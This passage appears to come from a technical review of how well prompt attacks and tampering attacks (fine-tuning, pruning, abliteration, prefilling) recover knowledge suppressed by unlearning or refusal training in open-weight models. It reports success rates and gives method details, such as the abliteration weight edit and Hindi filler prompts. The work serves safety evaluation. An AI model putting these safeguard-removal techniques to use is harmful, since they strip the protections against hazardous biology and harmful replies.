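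In the paper's compute table, fine-tuning took 1 to 16 forward passes and the same number of backward passes. The shortest GCG run used 320 times as many forward passes as the longest of these fine-tuning runs. The paper's list of training settings also includes some runs of 25 and 50 steps, and the ratio for a 50-step run would be about 100.

These counts only roughly indicate the resources each attack required. Che and colleagues caution that the texts differed in length, so a pass did not always involve the same amount of computation. Full fine-tuning also needs enough memory to hold a gradient for each of eight billion weights, which a prompt attack does not. The table lists the hand-written prompt with zero passes, although someone had to write and revise it. Even so, more computation for fine-tuning cannot explain the gap. The prompt attacks may still have been the wrong ones, and using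 more computation on the same searches would not necessarily have fixed that.

### Further prompts on the released models

Anyone can now look for better prompts, because Che and colleagues released their 64 checkpoints on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with the full results for each.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested simple prompts on a wider set of unlearned models. The prompts rewrote the questions as conversations and poems, removed technical terms, translated the questions into other languages, or put irrelevant filler text before them. On the last RR checkpoint from the released suite, none of these changes raised accuracy by as much as one point. On the last PB&J checkpoint, the best rewording raised it by three points. For these two methods, the low prompt scores in the original study were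 therefore not simply the result of failing to try obvious alternative prompts.

ELM gave a different result. Jang and colleagues tested versions released by ELM's own developers. Adding a few paragraphs of meaningless Hindi placeholder text before each question raised the accuracy of the version based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 33% to 54%. In the original study, the best of the five input-space attacks raised the ELM model's accuracy to 38%. The two models come from separate training runs, so the 54% cannot replace the 38%. If the original study's model also gained 21 points over its accuracy without an attack, it would reach 45%, and its access gap would be 26 points instead of 33.

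On an ELM version of Zephyr-7B, another small open-weight model, the Hindi filler raised accuracy from about 30% to 57%, while translating the questions into Hindi did not help. Jang and colleagues do not know why the filler works, but suggest that the way the model splits the text into tokens may disrupt the learned suppression. Few people would have guessed this prompt, which contains no biology, but finding it required no gradients. Five published methods can therefore miss a prompt that recovers much of the knowledge and takes little compute to find.

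Other prompts of this kind could shrink the gaps in the table, and a better tampering attack could widen them. For most of the methods, the gaps have little room to widen, since tampering already brought five of the six fluent models to within six points of the original 70%.

### One base model and a multiple-choice test

The design isolates the effect of the attack unusually well because the models share a starting point, training material and test. Differences between models or tasks therefore cannot explain why RR scores 28% under prompt attacks and 66% under tampering attacks. This result is good evidence that prompts can miss most of what brief fine-tuning recovers from an unlearned model.

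The gap may be a different size in other models, as Che and colleagues acknowledge. Every model in the study derives from the same eight-billion-parameter model, and the eight checkpoints from a training run are stages of one model, so the 65 models are far from independent tests. A larger model might follow unusual prompts better, which would narrow the gap, or it might have more suppressed knowledge to recover, which would widen it. The study also measures knowledge that researchers deliberately suppressed with methods built for the purpose. Without that step the result can be very different, as in the original model, where the gap was −4.

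WMDP-Bio adds further uncertainty because a model can get some of its questions right without reading them. O'Brien and colleagues identified 405 questions, or 31.81% of the test, that models could answer from the choices alone, for instance because one option looks more like a correct answer. A model that got all of these right and guessed on the other 868 would score about 49%. The six fluent models scored between 57% and 71% after tampering, so such shortcuts are unlikely to explain their whole recovery, but they could explain a good part of it, and all of TAR's 36%.

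The test can also miss knowledge when a model doesn't answer in the expected format. Jang and colleagues found that an RMU version of Zephyr-7B answered with a single letter from A to D less than 40% of the time. It was right on about 39% of the questions it answered that way, compared with 30% when they counted its most probable letter as its answer to every question. An overall score near 25% can therefore come from a model that retains some knowledge but often gives unusable output.

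Choosing the right letter also doesn't show that a model can explain the answer. The BlueDot project examined explanations from two unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions where tampering had changed their answer. Only 40% of the explanations from one model and 47% from the other supported the correct choice. The rest contradicted it, made no sense or gave no support for it. The samples were small, and some of the incoherence came from the unlearning itself, since the figures were only 63% and 60% on questions that the models had answered correctly both before and after tampering.

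## Whether tampering results predict or bound prompt attacks

The 65 unlearned models can also be used to test whether tampering results predict the success of prompt attacks and whether they bound it. Evaluators worry most about prompts that nobody has tried yet, which can't be included in an experiment, so Che and colleagues used their five input-space attacks as stand-ins. They measured each attack's success as the number of points it added to a model's WMDP-Bio score, then asked how well the tampering results predicted the prompt attack results.

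### Which tampering attacks track prompt attacks

Four tampering attacks had clear positive correlations with input-space success: embedding perturbation, latent perturbation, pruning and benign fine-tuning (training on Wikipedia text). The correlations were less consistent for the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers, and these two attacks also differed from each other. Grouping the attacks by similarity showed that LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning on biology papers were less alike than input-space and latent-space attacks were. It also placed pruning and benign fine-tuning next to the prompt attacks that use no gradients.

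The attacks that recover the most knowledge are the poorest guide to how models rank under prompts. A likely reason is that they recover nearly everything. Tampering brought the best checkpoints of the six fluent methods to between 57% and 71%, however well those models had resisted prompts, which leaves little variation to correlate with prompt results. Pruning and benign fine-tuning are weaker and probably succeed only where the suppression is shallow, and prompts may succeed on the same models. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk on the paper, Casper (2025) suggested pruning as a proxy for a model's vulnerability to prompt attacks that the evaluator doesn't know about.

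The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supplied a proprietary prompt attack as a harder test. Only the co-authors from the institute had access to it and knew how it worked. The correlations were weaker for this attack, but those for pruning and benign fine-tuning were still clear.

Tampering results were even less predictive when the institute's own biology test replaced WMDP-Bio. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.64, so WMDP-Bio accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other test. Che and colleagues checked whether tampering results on WMDP-Bio could explain any of the remaining variation, and only pruning and benign fine-tuning had more than a weak correlation with it. They conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks. This seriously limits its use to evaluators, because a multiple-choice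 test is usually a substitute for some task they care about more.

### What the eleven attacks have in common

Che and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which summarises many separate scores with a few combined ones. Their table had a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks, and each cell held the gain in WMDP-Bio accuracy. They subtracted each column's average, then multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score, so that a model's influence is proportional to that score. RR's best checkpoint, with a score of 0.96, counts about eleven times as much as TAR's, at 0.09.

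The analysis treats each row as a point in eleven dimensions. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first three directions accounted for 89% of the variation, compared with about 27% if the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable. The researchers interpret this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms in the model.

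This is reasonable, but the 89% makes the support for prediction look stronger than it is. The first component appears to separate the two attacks that fine-tune on biology papers from all the others, so some of the structure reflects a difference between those attacks and prompts. The published procedure also centres the columns without rescaling them, so an attack whose gains vary widely contributes far more variation than one whose gains are all small. At the best checkpoints of the fluent methods, tampering added 31 to 47 points and prompts added 1 to 14. Much of the 89% may therefore describe the fine-tuning attacks, and some of the differences in prompt success may be in the other 11%.

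### Predicting the most successful prompt attack

Che and colleagues tested prediction more directly with regression. For each model, they tried to predict the gain from the most successful of six input-space attacks (the five standard ones and the institute's) using the gains from a small set of attacks that an evaluator with limited time might have run. They fitted each regression on the models from all but one unlearning method, tested it on the method left out, and repeated this for every method. Leaving out a whole method approximates the situation of an evaluator who doesn't know how a model was trained. It also prevents the regression from predicting one checkpoint from its neighbours in the same training run.

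With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.77 when all four were input-space attacks and 0.83 when the set could include tampering. Squaring these gives R², the share of variation explained, of 59% and 69%. The paper's appendix reports that allowing tampering raised R² by 0.05 to 0.1 across sets of different sizes.

Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers chose the sets, since they reported the best-performing one in each case. They also excluded one input-space attack at a time from the possible predictors, which left five attacks and only five possible sets of four. Adding the six tampering attacks makes 330 sets possible. These include the original five sets, so the best of the 330 cannot do worse than the best of the five, and it would usually do better even if tampering carried no information.

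Che and colleagues point to an effect in the opposite direction. The results of GCG and AutoPrompt, the two most effective input-space attacks, had a correlation of 0.88, so when one is left out, the predictors still include a similar attack. A new real-world attack may not resemble any of the predictors, and tampering results could then add more to the prediction than they did here. It isn't clear which of the two effects is larger.

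Each of the five best sets of three attacks contains at least one tampering attack and at least one input-space attack, so tampering improved the estimate as a supplement to prompting. The typical error was about 0.045, presumably 4.5 percentage points, since the paper expresses accuracy as a fraction elsewhere. That error is too large to distinguish the five methods for which prompts added only one or two points.

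Tampering results did not consistently improve the regression's predictions when the researchers averaged across all input-space attacks. The input-space attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so an evaluator who has run one already has a good predictor of the next. If the researchers selected sets the same way for this average, the lack of consistent improvement also suggests that selection alone does not produce a large improvement.

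### How often the bound held

The better of the two fine-tuning attacks, LoRA or full-parameter, did at least as well as the best of the five input-space attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as the institute's attack on 60 of the 65. The second count is more relevant to unknown prompts, since most of the researchers had no access to the institute's attack.

Jang and colleagues later found that Hindi filler text raised their ELM model to 54%. This is also consistent with the bound, since tampering brought Che's separately trained ELM model to 71%.

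However, the bound was loose. For the RR model, it was 38 points above the best prompt. The original model's 70% would have been almost as good a ceiling, and it required no attack. Tampering is more useful to an outsider who doesn't have that figure.

### Eight methods and 65 models

Each unlearning method's checkpoints are stages of a single training run, so the number of independent observations is closer to eight than to 65. Che and colleagues therefore use the p-values in their plots only as a rough guide.

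If a study finds a correlation of 0.8 across 65 independent models, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.69 to 0.87. With eight models, it would run from about 0.22 to 0.96, which is compatible with a very weak relationship. A small sample also makes the bound harder to test. If the bound failed for 30% of unlearning methods, a sample of eight methods would still contain no failures about 6% of the time. The five failures against the institute's attack could also all belong to one method.

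A single method can change the correlation between prompt gains and tampering gains. Across the best checkpoints of the six fluent methods, the correlation between the best prompt gain and the best tampering gain is 0.47, calculated from the paper's rounded scores. Without ELM, which had the largest gains from both kinds of attack, it is −0.65. Tampering here mostly means fine-tuning on biology papers, so this does not contradict the results for pruning or benign fine-tuning, but those results also come from only eight methods.

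Using several checkpoints from one run may also create a correlation between prompt and tampering gains. Early in unlearning, a model still answers most questions correctly, so no attack can add much. Later, every attack can add more because there is more to recover. Both gains then rise as unlearning proceeds, even if prompts and tampering work in unrelated ways. Weighting by unlearning score reduces this problem because early checkpoints count for less, and the regressions that leave out a whole method reduce it further. Those regressions are the study's best evidence for prediction, despite the doubts about how the predictors were selected.

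### Later unlearning studies

Later work repeats parts of this comparison and reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about which tampering attack best predicts the results of prompt attacks. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that robustness to jailbreak prompts aligns closely with robustness to fine-tuning on the forgotten subject, but not with robustness to fine-tuning on unrelated data. In Che's experiments, fine-tuning on unrelated text tracked prompt attacks more closely than fine-tuning on biology did.

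The choice of fine-tuning data can reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods. The benchmark compared RMU with NPO (Negative Preference Optimization). After fine-tuning on three unrelated datasets, recovered performance on the forgotten material was 0.32 to 0.36 for the RMU model and 0.53 to 0.70 for the NPO model, which makes RMU look safer. After fine-tuning on the forgotten subject, it was 0.79 for RMU and 0.69 for NPO. An evaluator using these results as a proxy for prompt attacks would therefore prefer a different method depending on which of the two studies they followed, and there is not yet good reason to trust either on an unfamiliar model.

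The bound also depends on knowing which tampering attack is strongest. *RepSelect* (2026), which also measures WMDP-Bio, supports the use of fine-tuning on relevant material. In its experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, neither rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits nor fine-tuning on 282 documents of ordinary biology text or unrelated text beat fine-tuning on the relearning data, whichever unlearning method had been used. However, an attack that involves no training can sometimes recover just as much. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which removing certain directions from an unlearned model's activations raised its score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. An evaluator who relied on fine-tuning alone could miss a case in which altering the activations works better.

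### Refusal-trained models and multi-turn attacks

In their companion experiment on nine variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Che and colleagues scored the replies with StrongREJECT. Eight of the models, including the original, were trained to refuse harmful requests. The ninth was an "uncensored" version that its developer had fine-tuned to comply with any request. The tampering attacks used 16 or 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests, except for the benign attack, which used ordinary chat data.

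Tampering results bounded prompt attacks on eight of the nine models, the exception being the uncensored one. They were less useful for prediction, since they did not clearly correlate with results from the standard input-space attacks. Nine models are too few to settle the question. Even if the models were independent, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and all nine share the same ancestor.

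Three principal components accounted for 96% of the variation in this experiment. This is less striking than it sounds, because nine models can vary in at most eight directions. The uncensored model may also have increased the figure. It complies readily without any attack, so no attack can add much, and small gains from every attack make the attacks look related.

The results were different for Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. Tampering success correlated well with Cascade's success, although this again rests on nine models. But tampering did not generally exceed Cascade, so its success rate was not an upper bound. The fine-tuning scores would have helped an evaluator identify the models most at risk, but an evaluator who used them as a ceiling would have underestimated what a persistent user could obtain.

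The comparison was uneven because Cascade had a whole conversation, while the tampered models were tested with single messages. Running Cascade on the fine-tuned models might have restored the bound. A tampering score is an upper bound only for prompt attacks that have no advantage over the tampering test, such as extra turns or more attempts.

### Whether the bound depends on suppression

Two of the exceptions are the uncensored model and the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has an access gap of −4 points on WMDP-Bio. Nobody had suppressed the measured behaviour in either model, which suggests that the bound holds mainly where training has hidden something that fine-tuning can restore.

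This is an inference from two models, and Che and colleagues do not test it. The released checkpoints would allow a test. If the inference is right, the failures should be concentrated among the early checkpoints, where unlearning had barely begun. The inference also does not explain why the bound failed against Cascade, a stronger prompt attack, even though most of the nine models had suppressed behaviour. Suppression may make the bound more likely to hold, but it does not guarantee it.

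Evaluators run the test because they often don't know whether a model is hiding an ability. If the bound depends on suppression, they need that same information to judge how reliable the bound is.

### Safeguards trained against fine-tuning

Casper drew a stronger conclusion in his talk, arguing that fine-tuning is empirically at least as good as any other way of eliciting a harmful capability. Robustness to fine-tuning on a few examples could therefore, he argued, support a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). By this reasoning, if fine-tuning fails to elicit a capability, prompts should fail too.

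The 65 models provide little evidence for that step. Fine-tuning undid the unlearning in nearly all of the well-unlearned models, so the bound held there because the fine-tuning scores were high. The argument depends on the bound holding where fine-tuning scores are low. Only TAR resisted fine-tuning, and its models could barely produce coherent text.

Newer studies examine models that developers have trained specifically to resist fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, tested three open-weight models under what it calls training-free tampering:

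- Qwen3.5-9B
- SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining
- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "self-destructive" safeguard, designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model

One family of attacks combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other removed the internal representation of refusal. Harmful responses rose substantially, and safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning were brittle against these attacks, which require fewer resources. The first family changes only text, so it counts as an input-space attack here despite the paper's label.

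*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measures how well similar attacks work against two safeguards on models with one to eight billion parameters. The first, TAR, is used here to preserve refusals. The second, SEAM, is a self-destructive safeguard that trains the model so that the gradient for harmful text points away from the gradient for harmless text. A fine-tuning step that makes the model better at harmful tasks should then make it worse at ordinary ones.

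Their prefilling attack used one fixed, compliant opening for every reply. The other attack, abliteration, removes a "refusal direction" from the model. The researchers averaged the activations at a given layer for 128 harmful prompts and for 128 harmless ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives the direction r. They then replaced a weight matrix W in that layer with:

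W′ = W(I − αrrᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 1, the part of the input that lies along r has no effect on the edited matrix's output. The edit changes the weights, so it is a tampering attack, but it needs no training or gradients.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful reply to requests from BeaverTails, a harmfulness benchmark.

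| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

The abliteration figures favor the attacker because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 combinations of layer and strength, and counted a request as successful if any of them produced a harmful reply. With a single combination chosen in advance on other requests, the attack still succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM, but only 6% against TAR. SEAM's weakness is therefore large and easy to exploit, while exploiting TAR's depends on many attempts.

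Prefilling, the only input-space attack in the study, had little effect on the safeguarded 8B models but more on a small Qwen model. SEAM, a safeguard against fine-tuning, reduced the Qwen model's harmful replies to direct requests from 30% to 1%. Under prefilling, however, the model gave harmful replies 34% of the time with SEAM and 27% without SEAM, so the safeguard made it no safer against this simple attack. The study also used a single fixed opening, which is a weak version of the attack. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that openings written for a specific model could raise success further on recent reasoning models.

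None of these results shows prefilling outperforming fine-tuning on the same model. In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and SEAM, fine-tuning produced harmful replies to 73% of requests, compared with 6% for prefilling, so the fine-tuning result still bounds the prefilling result in that comparison. However, the results do undermine the inference that a safeguard built against fine-tuning also protects against prompt attacks.

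This inference is weak because fine-tuning can fail even when the model has the ability, and SEAM is designed to make it fail. If SEAM works, the fine-tuned copy breaks down and scores low, while the original weights still contain the harmful knowledge. A prompt acts on those original weights without triggering the breakdown, so the broken copy's score is not an upper bound on what prompts can elicit.

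TAR has a related weakness, since its training simulates certain fine-tuning attacks and may not protect against other attacks. The separate experiment compared these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also included a new defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training.

| Safeguard | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 77% | 99% |
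| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% |

TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning by 26 points and that of abliteration by 16, so some of its protection carried over to abliteration. ART lowered abliteration's success rate by 34 points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Abliteration was the stronger attack in every row except ART's, so fine-tuning results did not bound the success of even other kinds of tampering. TAR's 83% after abliteration is far above the 26% in the earlier table, although the base model and benchmark are the same, so the figures should only be compared within each experiment.

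Resistance to fine-tuning is hard to establish. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a review in which developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers found that the best withstood several hundred. A low fine-tuning score may therefore reflect either a weak attack or a strong safeguard.

A high fine-tuning score is a useful warning that an ability may be present, but a low score is much weaker evidence that prompts will fail, particularly if the developer trained the model to resist fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing prompts, internal representations and weights before a model's release. Testing each separately can miss attacks that combine them. On the 3B Llama model with SEAM, Kuo and colleagues obtained harmful replies to 20% of requests with prefilling, 41% with abliteration and 80% with both. *Jailbreak-Tuning*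 (2025) also combines attacks, pairing a fine-tuning method with a matching way of prompting the model.

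## Whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or teaches it

The best tampering score usually comes from fine-tuning, which is also how developers teach models new things. An unlearned model may therefore learn some WMDP-Bio answers from the biology papers used to attack it, which would inflate the access gap. In the invented example from earlier, the best prompt reached 36% and fine-tuning reached 62%, a gap of 26 points. If the papers taught the model 10 of those points, only the other 16 reflect hidden knowledge that the prompts missed.

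Scores alone cannot show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with training. The difference matters most for models that people can only prompt. Someone who downloads the weights can run the same fine-tuning and get a capable model either way, although teaching an ability takes more data than unlocking one.

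### A single training step

Che and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on two sets of biology papers, one hazardous and one not. Their shortest attack made a single update to the model's weights, using 64 passages from the non-hazardous set. It raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

The models could hardly have learned so much from so little text. The 64 passages were at most 512 tokens each, so they contained at most 32,768 tokens in total. A gain of 25 percentage points on a test of 1,273 questions is about 318 extra correct answers. Each passage would have had to supply about five of those answers on average, despite coming from papers chosen for being harmless, and the model would have had to learn them all in one update.

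The paper describes its longer attacks inconsistently. The main text gives a maximum of 16 steps and 128 examples, but the four runs listed at 25 or 50 steps used 400 examples each. One of these four went through its examples twice in batches of 16, which makes 50 steps, but the table gives 25. These inconsistencies don't affect the single-step result, but they matter for the highest scores after tampering, which may come from the longer runs. Two of those runs used hazardous papers, and 400 passages on the subject of the test give the model more opportunity to learn new material.

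The single-step result is stronger evidence that fine-tuning did not teach the model biology than that the model recovered biology knowledge, because a model can improve on WMDP-Bio without recovering any facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. An unlearned model scoring 26% would gain 20 points if it regained only this habit, which is close to the 25-point gain in question. The best scores after tampering are harder to explain this way.

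Recovery speed also has no natural threshold for deciding whether the knowledge was already there. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) objects that nobody knows how many steps recovery would take if the knowledge were really gone. Without that baseline, even recovery in 16 steps does not prove that the knowledge was there. Slow recovery does not prove that it was gone either, since some safeguards work by slowing fine-tuning.

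### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger address this by controlling what the model could learn from the training data. They start with facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, none of which helps anyone guess the others. They split these at random into a training part, T, and a test part, V, then fine-tune the unlearned model on T and ask it about V. Because T contains no information about V, a high score on V must come from what was already in the weights. The fine-tuning can still work as an attack because unlearning suppressed T and V together, so practice at answering questions about T may lift the suppression from both.

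The test rests on a precise definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if and only if:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If it is zero, the unlearned weights contain no information about which year is correct.

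Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and facts it had learned in pretraining. These were the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU in categories with little in common, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each run trained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. Deeb and Roger then calculated:

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

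Both models have practised the test format by this point, so the unlearned model gets no special advantage from practice.

The researchers tested RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on random wrong answers. With settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88%. On the historical dates, they increased RMU's strength until the model scored only 25% on the material it was supposed to keep, and training on T still recovered much of the unlearned knowledge.

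The recovery rate makes these results look slightly stronger than they are because it doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a model that guessed every answer would score 25% and still have a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, so the attack would have restored about 37 of the 45 points above chance, or 81%.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their method could distinguish absent knowledge from hidden knowledge. For the absent case, they assigned random birth years to invented people, then trained a model that had never seen this data on some of the birth years. Its best accuracy on the rest, across several training settings, was 31.2%. Taking the best of several results tends to raise the score, so 31.2% is close enough to the 25% expected from guessing to suggest that the training taught the model little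 or nothing about the remaining birth years.

For the hidden case, they taught Llama the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then ran unlearning on only the second half, which left the facts in the first half untouched. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82%. Training on T brought accuracy on V back up to 83%.

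When unlearning could change any layer, the recovery rate for birthdays stayed high with RMU but was below 35% with the other two methods. Facts that a model learns in a brief round of fine-tuning may be easier to erase than facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger warn that experiments that teach a model facts before unlearning them can therefore make an unlearning method look more robust than it would be in practice.

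A low score on V is weaker evidence than a high one. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T would not recover the facts in V. Training can also teach the test answers indirectly, because many facts are connected. If the training set reveals that Anna is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carla's father, the model can deduce who Carla's grandmother is, so a question about her tests reasoning as well as hidden knowledge. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) studied such deductions using a synthetic dataset of family relationships, and found that current methods could not remove even a single fact so thoroughly that it couldn't be deduced from others while keeping the model useful. Skills are even harder than facts to divide between T and V, because practice on some coding problems helps with others.

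Che and colleagues did not separate their fine-tuning data from the test questions in this way, so their longer runs on hazardous papers could have taught the model some answers. But Deeb and Roger tested RMU and a form of gradient difference on a closely related model, with many of the same questions, and found that most of the knowledge came back without being taught. Teaching therefore probably does not explain most of the recovery in Che's experiments on those two methods.

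### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first filtered out text about hazardous biology, so those models had seen little about the subject. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The stricter version discarded everything flagged, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The weaker version differed only in the final phase, where it kept flagged documents that a small classifier labeled harmless.

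The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens from papers on hazardous biology, about 9,300 times as much text as in Che's single-step attack. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, while safeguards added after pretraining lasted several hundred at most. Teaching a model this material from scratch therefore seems to take far more training than Che's attacks used.

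Fine-tuning on unrelated text is even more useful for separating recovery from teaching. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned several models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. One model had learned the biology in pretraining, and circuit breaking had then suppressed that knowledge. The others had been pretrained on data filtered to remove the biology. Fine-tuning quickly undid the suppression in the first model but did not change the filtered models' biology scores. The models had the same architecture and were fine-tuned on the same articles, so the articles can't have taught the answers. The most plausible explanation is that the first model still had the knowledge in its weights and the others did not.

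The filtered models are an imperfect baseline for Che's models. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered version scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 70% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a stronger model may learn new facts faster. An unlearned model may also keep related biology that the filter removed, since the researchers chose to filter too much rather than too little. That related knowledge could help it relearn facts faster than a filtered model, even if unlearning had erased them.

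Scores can also rise when an attack neither recovers nor teaches biology. O'Brien and colleagues optimised perturbations of the filtered models' activations. This attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, even though the researchers had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It failed when they scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. They suspect the attack had taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

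O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on biology papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to contain incorrect information. They expected this to suppress the models' knowledge further, but it often raised their scores. If the rewriting worked as intended, the false papers could not have taught correct answers. The researchers speculate that text that resembled biology was enough to help the models exploit heuristics in the test. An evaluator who saw only the higher score might have concluded that fine-tuning had revealed a hidden capability.

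The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models performed well when they had the abstract. In this case, supplying information in the prompt can reveal more than a short fine-tuning attack, which would not have taught a filtered model much.

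However, because the prompt supplied the facts, these correct answers show that the models can read and apply a biology abstract, not that they had hidden knowledge. Evaluators should exclude such prompts when measuring what a model has stored, but include them when assessing a model with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues note that the extra danger may be limited in that case, since a person could use the search tool directly. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the abstracts, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with abstracts.

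### How little information is enough

Pretraining a filtered copy of every model would be very expensive, so some researchers have looked for signs of elicitation in how little the fine-tuning adds.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) restricts the number of parameters that fine-tuning can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the difference in performance between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

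Fine-tuning only a few parameters can add little knowledge to a model, as a rough calculation shows. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that language models store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Specifying one of four options also takes two bits, so 100 parameters could store the answers to about 100 four-option questions. If training 100 parameters improves performance on thousands of varied questions, most of the improvement must come from the frozen weights. The estimate comes from whole models, so it may not hold exactly for so few parameters.

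The same calculation rules out much less for ordinary fine-tuning. At one answer per parameter, the 131,000 trainable parameters that a rank-16 LoRA adds to a single weight matrix could store every answer in WMDP-Bio about 100 times over. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning therefore does not rule out the possibility that training taught the model the capability.

Donoway and colleagues measure the information that the model takes from the training data. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), treats training as a way of sending a message. Suppose that Alice wants to send Bob the answers to n training questions. Bob has the questions, and both have the same model. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send it. An answer that the model can only guess from four options costs 2 bits, and one to which it gives a probability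 of 81% costs 0.3. After each answer, Alice and Bob train their copies on it in the same way, so later answers become cheaper to send. EDL is then:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

The first term sums the model's loss on each answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, measured just before the model trains on that answer. L_test(θ*) is the fully trained model's average loss per answer on new questions. The difference measures how much the model learned that also helps it answer new questions.

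Consider two invented models, each trained on 100 four-way questions. Both start by guessing, at 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.3 bits on new questions. The first reaches that level after two examples:

EDL = (2 × 2 + 98 × 0.3) − 100 × 0.3 = 3.4 bits

The other improves steadily across all 100 examples, with an average cost of 1.15 bits:

EDL = 100 × 1.15 − 100 × 0.3 = 85 bits

The two models perform as well as each other both before and after training, but one needed 25 times as much information as the other. This suggests that training taught that model the capability, but elicited a capability the other model already had.

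*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, often a few bits from a single example. Controlled experiments linked this pattern to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

EDL is most useful for skills, which a split-fact test handles badly. Memorising isolated facts adds little to EDL because those facts don't help with new questions, and training on random labels gives an expected EDL of zero. But EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model, so comparisons should hold the learning rate and other settings fixed. Early examples may also teach the model how to format its answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

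A low EDL alone does not prove that the ability was hidden, since a model that learns quickly may need few bits to acquire a new one. Researchers could also reasonably disagree about whether a model already had the ability to do a task if it knew several possible rules and needed only one example to identify which to apply.

### Which controls to run

An evaluator should count a gain from fine-tuning as hidden ability only to the extent that the gain remains when the training text cannot supply the answers and is larger than the gain of a comparable model that never had the knowledge. The table applies this rule to the invented model whose best prompt score is 36%.

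| Model | Training text | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | Biology papers that may contain answers | 28% | 62% |
| Unlearned | Biology papers without the answers | 28% | 57% |
| Never exposed to the material | Biology papers without the answers | 26% | 32% |
| Original, before unlearning | Biology papers without the answers | 70% | 71% |

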